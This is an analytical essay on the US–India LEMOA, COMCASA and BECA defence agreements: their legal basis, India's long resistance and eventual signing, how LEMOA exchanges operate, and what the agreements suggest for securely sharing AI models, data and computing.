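# LEMOA, COMCASA and BECA: the US–India defense agreements as a model for sharing AI securely

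## The agreements and why American law requires them

Between 2016 and 2020, India and the United States signed three military agreements: LEMOA on logistics, COMCASA on encrypted communications, and BECA on maps and other geospatial data. American officials call them foundational agreements, meaning standing agreements that US law or policy requires before the American military can exchange certain goods, equipment or data with a partner. The United States has signed similar agreements with dozens of countries. India refused for years, largely to protect its strategic autonomy, the policy of making its own decisions without binding itself to an alliance. The agreements let two countries that are not allies share sensitive equipment and data under rules both accept, so they may hold lessons for sharing artificial intelligence (AI).

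The two governments signed the first agreement, the Logistics Exchange Memorandum of Agreement (LEMOA), in Washington on 29 August 2016, while Defence Minister Manohar Parrikar was visiting his American counterpart, Ashton Carter. The Indian government's announcement, which appears in Business Standard's *India and the United States Sign the Logistics Exchange Memorandum of Agreement*, lists the support that each country's forces may give the other's, including food, fuel, transport, medical care and spare parts.

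India and the United States signed the Communications Compatibility and Security Agreement (COMCASA) in New Delhi on 6 September 2018, at the first "2+2" dialogue between their foreign and defence ministers. Mike Pompeo and James Mattis represented the United States, and Sushma Swaraj and Nirmala Sitharaman represented India (DoD News, 2018). COMCASA allows the United States to supply India with encrypted communications equipment, which the two militaries can use to exchange data.

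The United States and India signed the last of the three agreements, the Basic Exchange and Cooperation Agreement (BECA), at the third 2+2 dialogue in October 2020. Its parties are the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which makes the Pentagon's maps, and India's Ministry of Defence, according to ThePrint's *The 3 foundational agreements with US*, an Indian news report from the time of the signing. BECA covers nautical and aeronautical charts, magnetic and gravity data, and imagery, most of it unclassified.

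Two further documents cover classified information. The General Security of Military Information Agreement (GSOMIA) of 2002, which took fifteen years to negotiate, commits each country to protect the other's classified military information. The Industrial Security Annex of 2019 extends the arrangement so that private firms in the two countries can transfer classified technology to each other, according to the Congressional Research Service's *India-U.S.: Major Arms Transfers and Military Exercises* (2026). GSOMIA and COMCASA do different jobs, though ThePrint describes GSOMIA as an early and rudimentary variant of COMCASA. The Pentagon also treats them separately. *Technology Transfer and Disclosure*, a chapter of the manual by which the Defense Security Cooperation Agency runs government arms sales, includes a checklist for the assessment American officials may prepare before a partner formally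 asks for a sensitive weapon. One item covers whether the country has signed a GSOMIA, and others cover a communications agreement of COMCASA's type and a BECA.

The texts of LEMOA, COMCASA and BECA are secret. *The U.S.-India Defense Relationship* (Rosen and Jackson, 2017), a legal study for the American research organisation CNA, therefore relies on the US statutes and on two agreements that the United States signed with South Korea, one on communications in 2008 and one on mapping in 2010. Rosen had negotiated mapping agreements for the US Department of the Navy and believed that they all follow one template. His evidence is good on what Washington normally proposes but weaker on what India accepted, since India bargained for its own versions and even had two of the names changed. Public knowledge of any particular clause comes from officials' descriptions, press reports or published agreements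 with other countries. Officials have read the text but choose what to disclose, and a clause quoted exactly from a Korean agreement may not appear in the Indian one.

### What a commander may not do without an agreement

The American demand for signed agreements stems from Congress's control of public money. A hypothetical case illustrates Rosen and Jackson's account of the law. During a peacetime exercise, an Indian frigate needs a pump part, and a nearby American destroyer has a spare.

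The part is public property, and Congress paid for it to keep American ships running. US law lets officials spend public money only for the purpose for which Congress granted it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, ruled in 1984 that this limit applies to military operations too. In practice, Congress expects equipment bought with the money to serve the same purpose, so a captain who gives the part away has diverted it. The captain may also violate the Anti-Deficiency Act, which bars officials from spending or committing more than Congress has provided. Some violations of the act carry criminal liability.

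Even if the Indian crew offers to pay in cash or stores of equal value, another rule bars the captain from accepting. An agency may not add to the budget Congress gave it by taking outside money or goods, which lawyers call augmentation of appropriations, unless a statute allows it. Most other countries have no such rule, and Rosen and Jackson concede that foreign officials find it alien. Narrow exceptions cover war and imminent humanitarian disaster, but not a routine exercise.

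The exchange becomes lawful when a statute authorises it and there is an agreement with the other government. For logistics, the statute is the part of the U.S. Code on *Acquisition and Cross-Servicing Agreements* (2023). It lets the secretary of defense sign an agreement for American forces to exchange support with a foreign military, and a companion provision lets the Pentagon credit any payment to the account that bore the cost. Before designating a country outside NATO for such an agreement, the secretary must consult the secretary of state, find that the designation serves US national security, and give Congress thirty days' notice. The secretary must also give Congress thirty days' notice before signing the agreement. For maps, the U.S. Code lets the secretary authorise the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to trade or supply mapping data abroad, but only where an agreement with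 the other government covers producing or exchanging it.

Defense articles, the legal term for weapons and other military equipment, carry further conditions. Under Section 3 of the Arms Export Control Act, the US government may not sell or lease them until the president finds that supplying them will strengthen American security and promote world peace. The recipient country must also promise not to retransfer them, meaning pass them to anyone outside its own government, or use them for any purpose other than the one for which the United States supplied them, unless the president consents first. It must also give them "substantially the same degree of security protection" as the United States would.

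A country that substantially violates its agreement through misuse, unauthorised transfer or poor security can lose American credits and loan guarantees. For misuse, it can also lose cash sales. It stays ineligible until the president determines that the violation has stopped and has received satisfactory assurances that it will not recur. These penalties depend as much on political will in Washington as on what the recipient did, because they require a formal determination by the president or Congress. The president can also keep cash sales going by certifying that ending them would seriously harm US security, unless Congress itself has declared the country ineligible.

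Section 3 covers articles that the government sells or leases, as well as cooperative projects. Rosen and Jackson draw from it the broader rule that any transfer of defense articles, including military information, needs a basis in statute and a bilateral understanding. Three routes satisfy that rule. The US government can sell the item to the foreign government, a company can export it under a government licence, or the two governments can conclude an international agreement backed by its own statute. The foundational agreements take the third route, which exists mainly so that forces in the field can deal with each other directly.

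The agreements were required only for some kinds of defense trade and cooperation. ThePrint reported that American law makes them mandatory for military alliances that involve exports of sensitive equipment, but India bought American C-17 and C-130J transport aircraft and P-8I patrol aircraft before it signed COMCASA or BECA. The aircraft came with commercial-grade communications and more limited navigation systems. The two navies also exchanged fuel before LEMOA, under a separate agreement. India could not get the restricted equipment and data, however, and the two militaries had no general authority to support each other.

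Rosen and Jackson also set out who negotiates and who carries out each type of agreement. With the mapping agency's present name, their scheme looks like this:

| Indian agreement | Generic US form | Statute (title 10, U.S. Code) | Who negotiates for the US | Who implements for the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEMOA | Acquisition and Cross-Servicing Agreement (ACSA), or Logistics Support Agreement (LSA) | Sections 2341–2350 | Office of the Secretary of Defense | Regional military commands and other Pentagon components |
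| COMCASA | Communications and Information Security Memorandum of Agreement (CISMOA) | Sections 2350f and 421 | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who delegates to the regional commands | Regional military commands, sometimes with other agencies |
| BECA | BECA | Section 454 | National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | The same agency, with military mapping and weather agencies |

The section numbers still match the current code. The statutes fit the agreements closely for logistics and maps, but less closely for communications. Section 2350f, *Procurement of communications support and related supplies and services*, allows exchanges of equal value with an "allied country" for terms of no more than five years. The NATO members, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea count as allied countries. India would qualify only if the secretary of defense designated it with the secretary of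 state's concurrence. COMCASA's text is secret, so it is unclear whether the agreement relies on this section at all. Section 421 only lets the secretary of defense spend money on cryptologic support arrangements with foreign countries, and regulates that spending. It does not include the standards of accountability for encryption material that Rosen and Jackson describe.

The strongest source of the COMCASA requirement is Pentagon policy. DSCA's manual requires buyers of systems with American encryption to sign a CISMOA "or other binding INFOSEC [information security] agreement". The Pentagon could in principle accept a differently named document that served the same purpose, and with COMCASA it accepted at least a different name. Whether a requirement comes from policy or statute matters to anyone designing a new agreement, because the executive branch can revise its own policy but needs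 Congress to change a statute.

### Permission without obligation

Most foundational agreements are framework agreements, which set the terms for exchanges but oblige neither side to make any. Each exchange needs a further decision, often made through an implementing arrangement, a narrower agreement that authorises a particular transfer or series of transfers. Under a BECA, for instance, the two mapping agencies might arrange to share charts for one exercise or to survey uncharted water together.

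Rosen and Jackson infer from the standard American form that LEMOA probably contains no promise to supply any particular item. For BECA, they rely on the Korean text and on Rosen's experience that such agreements almost always state that no specific transaction is mandatory. The logistics statute provides that no agreement under it may commit American forces to hostilities, so that limit applies to LEMOA regardless of its secret text.

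COMCASA fits the description less well. Rosen and Jackson found agreements of its type "a bit more prescriptive", and the published ones heavily emphasize written standards that both militaries adopt so that their equipment can connect. A country that takes American encryption equipment also takes on duties, but it is not required to take any. A retired Indian official told ThePrint that COMCASA does not commit India to buying American systems. The United States can also refuse to provide encryption equipment. Under the DSCA manual, American officials approve releases separately from the agreement, and neither a partner's wish to connect with American forces nor a pending weapons sale is enough to justify one.

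That freedom puts the weaker party to any exchange at a disadvantage. India may decline to refuel an American ship, but the United States may also decline to send a satellite image on the day India most wants it. The agreements let each side ask for support without guaranteeing it, though Rosen and Jackson fairly argue that having them "on the shelf" gives commanders on both sides more options when something unforeseen happens. The absence of a legal duty also leaves open the political question of whether regular use creates dependence or expectations, which was much of what worried Indian critics.

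### The question about AI

The two governments have said that they want to work together on AI. The fact sheet for their ten-year defence framework, the U.S. Department of War's *Framework for the U.S.-India Major Defense Partnership* (2025), calls for this collaboration and, in a separate passage, for better secure communications, exchange of geospatial information and stronger protection of classified information. It does not set out how the two countries would protect the AI they share. The protection needed depends on what is shared. Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model, and the developer has no sure way of getting the copy back. Data, such as satellite images or health records, can leak or be used for a purpose the supplier never approved. Research is knowledge of methods, which spreads through papers, code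 and the people who did the work. People and companies in India already use American AI, and they can do so without receiving any weights. Under this arrangement, called hosted access, they use the model over a network while its owner or a cloud company keeps the weights and can cut off the service. Promises like those in the Arms Export Control Act, on use, retransfer and security, would apply directly to weights stored on an Indian server. They would be much less relevant to hosted access, and it is hard to see how anyone would enforce them on knowledge of methods.

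## Why India refused for years and then signed

### Fifteen years on the first agreement

India's resistance began long before LEMOA. In 1981, talks on selling India the F-5G fighter stopped because American officials feared that secrets about its engine would leak to the Soviet Union, which supplied many of India's weapons, according to *Customised Defence Agreements* (Paul, 2025). They also suspected that India would use the technology in its nuclear and space programmes. The two governments signed a memorandum on technology transfer in 1984, but the United States then insisted on a GSOMIA as well. India considered the GSOMIA an infringement of its sovereignty, and redundant given the memorandum, according to *And India takes a giant leap* (2005), an article in the Indian defence magazine FORCE. The Americans replied that without a GSOMIA the Pentagon would decide on each transfer separately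 and would tend to refuse.

Events outside the negotiation seem to have ended the deadlock. After the Soviet collapse, Indian officials struggled to get spare parts and began to look for other suppliers. The United States imposed sanctions after India's nuclear tests of 1998, but President George W. Bush waived them when India offered help after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Defence ministers Donald Rumsfeld and George Fernandes signed the GSOMIA on 17 January 2002, as tension mounted between India and Pakistan (Dawn, *US, India move to resume arms transfers*). Fernandes told parliament that the agreement would protect such classified information "as may be decided to be shared by each country" (Press Information Bureau, 2002), which left India free to share nothing.

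### "We have not said no"

Washington was soon pressing for a logistics agreement too. Bishoyi (2013), in *Logistics Support Agreement*, dates the first proposal to June 2004, though an American embassy cable of April 2005 mentions almost three years of effort. The Americans called their draft an Access and Cross-Servicing Agreement, but the word "Access" aroused so much opposition in India that the draft became the Logistics Support Agreement (LSA). The United Progressive Alliance (UPA), the Congress-led coalition that came to power in 2004, at first looked willing. It signed a ten-year defence framework with the United States in June 2005 and agreed in March 2006 to finalise the LSA as soon as possible.

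A. K. Antony became defence minister later that year and signed none of the agreements before he left the post in 2014. Leaked American cables, which *The Hindu* published in 2011, show Indian ministers and officials assuring diplomats year after year that their internal review was nearly complete. A cabinet colleague remembered Antony joking that "we have not said no," but that there were a great many procedures to follow. By the autumn of 2010 he was refusing openly. Shukla's *No defence agreements during Obama's visit* reported that Antony had told the US defense secretary, Robert Gates, that India would not sign the communications agreement or BECA, and that it was unwilling to sign the LSA.

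Accounts differ on who in New Delhi was delaying the agreements. In cables from 2009, American diplomats blamed civilian officials in the defence and foreign ministries for obstructing military leaders, especially in the navy, who wanted closer ties. Shukla's sources in the defence ministry told him that the military itself had advised Antony against the communications and mapping agreements. One senior air force officer asked him, "why should we be hustled into signing these agreements?" Both accounts could be true if the services wanted different things. The navy sailed far from home and stood to gain from American fuel and repairs, while the air force would have had to adopt American equipment and codes.

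The coalition's dependence on left-wing parties also mattered. According to domain-b's *India takes a measured stance in its military engagement with the US*, these parties objected to any association with the American military, and the government thought it prudent to turn down the LSA while it needed their support. That cannot be the whole explanation, because by 2013 Bishoyi counted the Left among the opposition parties, and the LSA was still waiting for approval from the cabinet's security committee.

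In *India-U.S. Defense Partnership*, the Indian foreign policy analyst C. Raja Mohan (2016) wrote that the UPA government began to reject drafts of the LSA that its own Defence Ministry had proposed and that Washington was ready to sign. Mohan strongly supported the agreement and names no source for this claim. However, Bishoyi had noted three years earlier that the government had never clearly objected to any provision of the text, which fits Mohan's account. If Mohan is right, better drafting could not have persuaded the UPA to sign.

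Antony told Dubey in *American embrace*, a 2016 article in the Indian magazine The Week, that India "did not want to be seen as a military partner of the US" and wanted to keep its strategic autonomy. Redrafting a clause would do little to ease a minister's worry about how signing would look.

### The objections and the American replies

Indian critics mainly feared that the agreements would lead to an alliance. When the next government accepted a logistics agreement in principle in 2016, Antony called it "the beginning of the end of the independence of India's foreign policy", and left-wing parties called it "dangerous and anti-national" (Deccan Herald). In *Wikileaks & India-US Defence Agreement*, published in the weekly of the Communist Party of India (Marxist), Raghu (2011) argued that the UPA had already taken India "decisively into the US strategic orbit" with the 2005 framework. Less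 partisan critics worried about India's relations with other powers. Kanwal Sibal, a former foreign secretary, wanted India to have good relations with several powers "rather than being seen as excessively leaning towards one power centre" (quoted in Bishoyi). The strategic analyst Brahma Chellaney expected the agreements to change India's special relationship with Moscow.

Rosen and Jackson wrote their reply for CNA under a US government contract. They argue that critics confused the agreements with the treaties that let the United States station forces in countries such as Japan and the Philippines. Those countries have American promises of defence, and they have quarrelled with Washington over bases and over who tries American soldiers accused of crimes. India has no such treaty and remains, in international law, "a free agent". Rosen and Jackson also point to members of the Non-Aligned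 Movement, the group of states outside the Cold War blocs that India helped to found, which had signed similar agreements:

| Country | Joined the movement | Agreements with the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 1961 | Mapping (1977), logistics (2010) |
| Singapore | 1970 | Classified information (1983), communications standards (1991), logistics (2011) |
| Malaysia | 1970 | Logistics (2005) |
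| South Africa | 1994 | Classified information (1998), logistics (2001), BECA (2013) |

The list shows that a country can sign and remain non-aligned. It is weaker evidence that signing does no political harm. Rosen and Jackson say that these countries have generally not raised concerns about sovereignty, but they cite only the State Department's register of treaties, which does not record domestic reactions. The four countries are also imperfect comparisons with India, because none of them has nuclear weapons or a rival like Pakistan that has long had close military ties with Washington. Singapore's agreement on communications standards is the only one in the table that resembles COMCASA.

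Bishoyi reports that India's objections held up an American logistics agreement with Sri Lanka for years, because New Delhi thought it would give American forces a foothold nearby. India dropped the objections as its relations with Washington improved, and Sri Lanka signed in March 2007. India was still refusing to sign such an agreement itself. Its view of these agreements seems to have depended more on trust and domestic politics than on their legal content.

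American military access caused political trouble in India even without an agreement. In January 1991, during the Gulf War, Prime Minister Chandra Shekhar's government let American military aircraft refuel in Bombay. It withdrew permission the next month, after the Congress party accused it of betraying non-alignment. The government could evidently withdraw access after granting it, which supports Rosen and Jackson's claim that access need not bind a government. The episode also explains why Indian politicians found it hard to treat refuelling as a technical matter.

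Critics also complained that the United States would gain more. American warships regularly pass through the Indian Ocean, while Indian ships rarely visit American ports. The Tribune's *An unequal agreement* called the logistics agreement "an unequal pact" because India was not a global power. Rosen and Jackson reply that India's navy was planning to operate further from home, and that exchanges at cost price would make joint exercises cheaper. Under the other two agreements, they add, most of the data would come from the United States at almost no charge. Their argument on cost is the stronger one, and some Indians agreed with it, including P. K. Ghosh, a retired naval officer who favoured the logistics agreement for its savings but opposed the other two. Gates admitted in New Delhi in January 2010 that the American side had not adequately explained the benefits to India.

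The complaint that the agreements were meant to promote arms sales is harder to dismiss. Varadarajan (2010), in *A partnership built on flawed assumptions*, warned that if India did not make the large purchases Washington expected, "much of the warmth in the relationship will evaporate". He argued that the agreements were meant to support "billions of dollars of business and thousands of American jobs". Rosen and Jackson accept that closer cooperation might indirectly lead to more sales, but find it less credible that sales were the purpose, since the agreements do not require India to buy anything. The cables suggest that American diplomats linked the agreements and arms sales more closely. In October 2009 the embassy recommended "nudging India to expand their commitments by signing the foundational agreements" and by going ahead with military sales, which it hoped would cement relations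 for decades. Still, India had already spent or committed more than $10 billion on American equipment by 2011 without signing any of the three, so large sales did not depend on them.

Rosen and Jackson also answer operational worries, including the fear that American equipment would expose Indian positions to Pakistan. They leave India's doubts about the United States as a supplier out of their list of six concerns and mention them only in a footnote. Yet Washington had cut off arms during India's wars with Pakistan in 1965 and 1971 and imposed sanctions after its nuclear tests. After the 1998 tests, even Britain withheld spare parts for India's Sea King helicopters because of American restrictions on them, according to FORCE. One source told the American embassy that the Indian army would never give American equipment to divisions facing Pakistan, because it expected supplies to stop if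 war broke out. The agreements cannot remove that fear because they oblige neither side to supply anything.

### What changed after 2014

Narendra Modi's government took office in 2014 and renewed the defence framework the following year. Talks on all three agreements resumed after Defence Minister Parrikar visited the United States in December 2015. The Quint reported that he asked the Americans for new proposals that addressed India's concerns, particularly on communications and mapping. In April 2016 he and Carter announced an agreement in principle on logistics, and they signed LEMOA that August.

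India won changes to the texts by persisting. Paul describes LEMOA as the first of the agreements with a text customised for India, different from the one the United States had signed with more than 60 countries. On the day the two countries signed COMCASA, Indian officials called it an "India-specific agreement" based on the generic American text but with its own safeguards, according to Deccan Herald's *COMCASA sets ground for transfer of US military tech*. The new names probably helped too, because Modi's ministers could say that they had not simply signed what Antony had refused.

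In June 2016, two months before India signed LEMOA, the United States declared it a Major Defense Partner. This suited India, which wanted privileged access without an alliance. Banerji, in *A Contemporary Assessment of the Maritime Impact of the India-US Foundational Agreements*, says the designation helped put India on a par with America's treaty allies, which could further weapons sales. Bishoyi had already noted that India wanted concessions Washington did not give everyone. The timing makes it plausible that India signed in exchange for the designation, but neither government is on record as having made that bargain.

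New wording and a new title cannot fully explain why India signed, especially if the UPA had turned down drafts of its own. In April 2016, The Wire's *The India-US Defence Partnership Is Not Out of the Political Woods Yet* found virtually no disagreements left over either the logistics or the communications text and attributed the remaining delay to a lack of political will. Even so, the communications agreement took more than two more years to sign.

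LEMOA, the logistics agreement, was probably the easiest to sign first. It had supporters even among people who disliked the other two agreements, and it did not require India to install American equipment. Officials also had a recent example of why it would be useful. A senior official told The Hindu that the armed forces had struggled to get supplies, spares and repairs on time while evacuating Indian citizens from Yemen in 2015. The order of signing may also just reflect how far each negotiation had got.

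Most analysts attribute much of the change to China. The Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore (ISAS, 2024) concludes that China "forced qualitative changes" in US–India defence cooperation. The Quincy Institute's *De-Risking the India Relationship* (2021) attributes "much, though not all" of the two countries' convergence to China's rise. White's *After the Foundational Agreements* (2021) cites shared concern about Chinese assertiveness and political commitment from both governments. The Heritage Foundation (2021) considers the Modi government less attached to non-alignment and more alarmed by China.

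But under Antony, concern about China had been a reason not to sign. Mohan recalls the UPA arguing that closer defence ties with the United States would upset Beijing. He says Modi decided that this restraint had won India little. China had not dropped its military cooperation with Pakistan or supported India's bid to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which controls nuclear exports. Since concern about China had earlier led India to refuse, the new government's judgement must have mattered as well as Chinese pressure.

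The case that Chinese pressure led India to sign is strongest for BECA. Indian and Chinese troops clashed in the Galwan area of Ladakh in June 2020, and India signed BECA on 27 October, while the border was still tense. Paul argues that the agreement would help India get advance information on Chinese deployments there. But the clash can explain only the timing. The two sides had been negotiating BECA for more than a decade, according to Defense News' *India, US sign intel-sharing agreement amid tension with neighboring China* (2020), and India had signed both LEMOA and COMCASA before the fighting.

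The dates, Antony's refusals and his stated reasons are well documented, but how much each cause mattered has to be inferred. The change of government looks like the best single explanation for the breakthrough in 2016. Governments led by Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party signed all three agreements, and an earlier coalition led by the same party had signed the GSOMIA. Paul writes that the Congress party now also regards strategic cooperation with the United States as vital, and he traces this change to the nuclear deal of 2005. That date is too early, because Antony spent the following years refusing to sign, and in 2016 Congress was still demanding that the government retract its decision.

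### What the delay cost and what it bought

For India, the main drawback of the delay was missing equipment. A leaked draft contract for six C-130J transport aircraft, which Shukla described in 2010, listed five items that the Americans had removed or changed and might restore once India signed a communications agreement. All five connected the aircraft with friendly forces on the ground. One was an identification system to stop an enemy from luring the crew to an unsecured landing ground with a fake message. The P-8I patrol aircraft came without secure voice equipment or the American data links Link-11 and Link-16. Rosen and Jackson note that P-8I crews could not see the same tactical picture as American forces during exercises, and the lack of agreements also limited cooperation against submarines.

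How much refusing to sign hurt India is open to dispute. In 2010 the head of the air force, P. V. Naik, said that going without the agreements "will not make any substantial difference to our operational capabilities". Drones were a bigger loss, because the US government cited the absence of COMCASA as one of its reasons for not supplying armed ones. It announced the sale of 31 MQ-9B drones in February 2024, more than five years after India signed COMCASA. The delay also cost money. Bishoyi estimated that a logistics agreement could save around $20 million for each exercise that Indian forces attended on American soil.

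In return, India got its own versions of the agreements, but they are secret, so the value of the changes is hard to judge. Some of the terms that officials announced may not have been concessions. For instance, they said that COMCASA requires no purchases, but neither does the standard American agreement. They also said that the United States would not share India's data with anyone else without India's consent, but Rosen and Jackson had already found that American data feeds could keep one partner's information from another. Their last assurance was that India would have full access to the relevant equipment with "no disruptions". If the text contains that promise, India won a significant concession on the point where it trusted the United States least.

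## LEMOA: exchanging fuel, repairs and port services

In late September 2020, during India's standoff with China after the Galwan clash, a P-8 patrol plane became the first US Navy aircraft to refuel at India's base in the Andaman and Nicobar Islands, near the Strait of Malacca. Braesch (2020), in *U.S. aircraft inaugural refueling in India*, described the paperwork for the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys the Pentagon's fuel. Her article shows how a LEMOA exchange works, from permission to payment.

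### From request to payment

Four years after signing LEMOA, the two countries still needed a separate, temporary order to trade fuel under it. The agency had signed one that allowed each country to buy fuel from the other between 1 January and 31 December 2020. It was also negotiating a long-term implementing arrangement, and planned to keep renewing the order each year until that was ready.

Even with the order in place, the Americans had to ask before an aircraft could land in the Andamans, and India had to agree. Mike Holgate, who headed the agency's international fuel agreements division, credited the US naval and air attachés in India with making the refuelling go smoothly.

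At the end of the order period, the agency adds up the sales and purchases, and both countries sign the tally. American officials then enter it in a Pentagon database, the ACSA Global Asset Tracking and Reporting System. When India owes money, the agency prepares a bill and the Pentagon's finance service invoices India's defence ministry. The United States bought the P-8's fuel, so in that case it owed India.

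Under the U.S. Code, American negotiators should try to agree that each military will charge the other what its own forces would pay for the same supplies from its stocks. If the host buys something from a contractor for the visitor, the visitor should get terms as good as the contractor gives the host's forces. If a partner rejects these rules, an American commander may buy from it only after analysing the price and finding it fair, and the United States charges the partner for American supplies at the prices set under the Arms Export Control Act.

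A country has twelve months to settle its debt by paying cash, returning the same kind of item, or supplying something else of equal value. If an Indian frigate took a pump part from an American destroyer, India could return an identical part instead of paying. Rosen and Jackson report that militaries with such agreements make every effort to avoid cash payments by balancing their accounts with goods.

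The figures below are invented. They show how a year's exchanges might add up.

| Month | Exchange (invented) | US owes India | India owes US |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Indian tanker refuels an American destroyer | $900,000 | |
| June | Indian frigate takes on fuel at Guam | | $600,000 |
| June | Guam provides the frigate with port services | | $150,000 |
| October | American patrol aircraft refuels at an Indian airfield | $60,000 | |
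| October | India feeds and lodges the aircraft's crew | $20,000 | |
| **Total** | | **$980,000** | **$750,000** |

The two countries can treat $750,000 of support in each direction as an exchange of equal value, and the United States then pays India the remaining $230,000. According to ThePrint (2017), under LEMOA neither country charges the other's visiting ships and aircraft on the spot, and the two settle the balance at the end of the year. If India left a balance unpaid for more than eighteen months after delivery, the secretary of defense could, with the secretary of state's agreement, deduct it from what the Pentagon owed India for other logistics.

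Congress limits these debts. In peacetime, the United States may run up at most $60 million a year in debts with a country outside NATO, of which at most $20 million can be for supplies, and at most $75 million in credits. The limits apply before netting and exclude fuel. In the invented year, only the $20,000 for the crew's food and lodging would count towards the limit on American debts. The secretary of defense must report to Congress every January on such exchanges, including any that remain unreconciled after a year.

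### What the parties may exchange

The statute allows exchanges of food, lodging, transport, fuel, lubricants, clothing, ammunition and spare parts. It also covers communications, medical, storage, training, repair, calibration and port services, the use of facilities, and "base operations support" and related construction. Forces may lend each other general-purpose vehicles and other non-lethal equipment, unless it is listed as significant military equipment on the US Munitions List.

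ThePrint's list of what LEMOA covers is almost the same, but it leaves out ammunition, base operations support and the use of facilities, the items most likely to alarm Indian critics. India may have negotiated them out of the text or merely left them out of the announcement. The list opens with the word "including", so the omissions don't prove that LEMOA excludes these items.

Under the statute, when the Pentagon barters, it may not accept property that the law forbids it to acquire. It may not transfer chemical munitions, or any material or data that the Atomic Energy Act controls. It may not use these agreements to buy what American companies could reasonably supply, or build up stocks in order to transfer them. It also may not use one country's agreement to send support to another country that has no agreement.

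### Consent and the fear of bases

According to the Indian government's announcement, published by Business Standard, LEMOA covers support during authorised port visits, joint exercises, joint training and disaster relief. The two countries must agree in advance, case by case, on support for any other cooperative effort. The Hindu reported that Parrikar and Carter described a stricter rule when they signed, under which every case would need individual clearance. Both descriptions can be right if India's approval of a port visit or an exercise also covers the supplies the visitors use during it.

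Many Indians feared that LEMOA would give the United States bases. The defence ministry's statement, which The Machinist reprinted, denied that the agreement provides for "any bases or basing arrangements". Carter told reporters, "It's not a basing agreement of any kind" (ARY News). He also said it would make operating together easier "when we choose to", according to Business Standard's *India-US sign military logistic agreement*. Both governments wanted to calm the critics, so their statements alone are not enough to establish that LEMOA excludes bases.

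Rosen and Jackson describe the 2014 agreement that gives American forces rotational access to bases in the Philippines. It lets the United States store fuel, vehicles and supplies at agreed sites in advance and improve the facilities there. The announced terms of LEMOA include nothing similar, which suggests that it is not a basing agreement. India has also limited American access in practice. Paul writes that the United States wanted to use aviation facilities in the Andamans, but India refused because it did not want to expose strategically important places to foreign militaries. It has allowed refuelling there only case by case.

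The critics had a stronger argument about American presence than about bases. Philip Campose, a former vice chief of the Indian army whom Rosen and Jackson quote, expected LEMOA to give American forces "regular access" to Mumbai, Visakhapatnam, Kochi and Port Blair. A navy that can count on fuel and repairs in four Indian ports needs a base less. But Campose added that either country could review its permission when the other was fighting a third country. Gurpreet Khurana, a retired Indian naval captain, thought that India could refuse the use of its facilities even for a proposed joint operation against terrorists in a neighbouring state.

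### How the two militaries have used it

The two sides took about a year after the signing to work out procedures. ThePrint's sources described a test during the Malabar naval exercise in July 2017, when an Indian tanker linked up with an American destroyer in the Bay of Bengal. The Indian and American armies used parts of LEMOA that September, during the Yudh Abhyas exercise in the United States. Holgate said the Americans had exchanged fuel only with the Indian navy and air force before the P-8 visited the Andaman base in 2020. That base belongs to a command that all three Indian services share.

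Ship repairs are better documented. In August 2022 the USNS Charles Drew became the first US Navy vessel to be repaired in an Indian shipyard, the Larsen & Toubro yard at Kattupalli, near Chennai. According to Paul, the USNS Matthew Perry followed in March 2023 and the USNS Salvor that July. The USNS Wally Schirra arrived at Kattupalli on 20 November 2026 for the fifth such repair, according to Free Press Journal's *US Navy's USNS Wally Schirra Arrives At Chennai's Kattupalli Shipyard For Repairs* (2026). Ten days later the American embassy cited the repair as a sign of expanding cooperation, as reported in IANS's *‘Great example of US-India partnership in action’* (2026). The four ships named here are supply and salvage ships, so repairing them has probably exposed few of the US Navy's most sensitive systems.

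The repairs are most likely done under separate contracts rather than LEMOA. Paul writes that the US Navy signed master ship repair agreements "under the LEMOA" with three yards: Kattupalli, Cochin Shipyard and Mazagon Dock in Mumbai. Webindia123's *India-US maritime cooperation grows as US Navy ship arrives at Kattupalli* (2026) gives the Master Ship Repair Agreement as the basis for the latest visit. LEMOA is between two defence ministries, which can settle their accounts in fuel or spare parts. The repair agreements are between the US Navy and individual shipyards, and Larsen & Toubro, a private company, would expect money. The navy would not have needed these agreements if LEMOA had been enough, though LEMOA may have made it politically easier for India to admit the ships.

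### Indian ports during the war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Within days Douglas Macgregor, a retired US colonel, said on American television that the US Navy was having to "fall back on India and Indian ports". On 4 March India's foreign ministry called the claim "fake and false" (NDTV, 2026). Officials said that LEMOA gives access only case by case and with explicit approval, according to StratNews Global's *Reports Of U.S. Using Indian Ports To Hit Iran Are Fake, False*. Unnamed sources added that Washington had not asked for logistical help with the war. On 21 March the ministry also rejected a claim that the United States had sought permission under LEMOA to bomb Iran from western India.

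If these denials are accurate, American forces did not use Indian ports for the war and India never had to refuse them, so the episode did not test India's veto. It also left LEMOA's limits unclear. IANS's *Govt debunks claims of US seeking Delhi's nod to use Indian territory* reported that the agreement does not permit either country to launch offensive operations from the other's territory. The officials in StratNews Global's report said only that approval was needed, which India could presumably give. Neither account covers the harder case of an American warship that refuels in Kochi and fires its missiles a week later. The American statute does not rule out such support, since it lifts the limits on debts and credits during active hostilities.

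India's treatment of Iranian ships is stronger evidence of its independence, since LEMOA evidently did not stop it from sheltering a ship from a navy the United States was trying to destroy. Foreign minister S. Jaishankar told parliament that Iran had asked on 28 February for three ships to dock in India, and that India agreed the next day (The Wire). One of them, the Lavan, reached Kochi on the day an American submarine sank another Iranian warship off Sri Lanka, according to The Times of Israel's *India letting Iran warship dock after US sank another off Sri Lanka* (2026).

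The United States also needs case-by-case consent from Britain, a treaty ally. IANS reported that Washington sought permission to use British bases against Iran, and that Britain agreed to strikes on missile sites threatening ships in the Strait of Hormuz.

### What carries over to AI

An AI agreement could borrow LEMOA's procedure. The two governments would settle general terms once, issue orders for a fixed period, and keep the right to turn down any request. The procedure would suit computing time, which a supplier can measure, price and stop providing, as it can with fuel. It could also work for hosted access to a model, because the host can record how much each customer uses.

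LEMOA's approach would suit model weights much less well. The supplier's veto would protect the weights only until the first delivery, and returning them "in kind" would do little to protect them if the recipient had kept a copy.

LEMOA also offers little guidance on keeping shared information secret. The American logistics statute has no section on protecting classified information. The records it requires track what each country owes and would not show who had opened or copied a file. Congress handled nuclear data by excluding them from these exchanges. LEMOA's secret text may contain security rules, but the terms India announced mention none.

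## COMCASA: lending encrypted communications equipment

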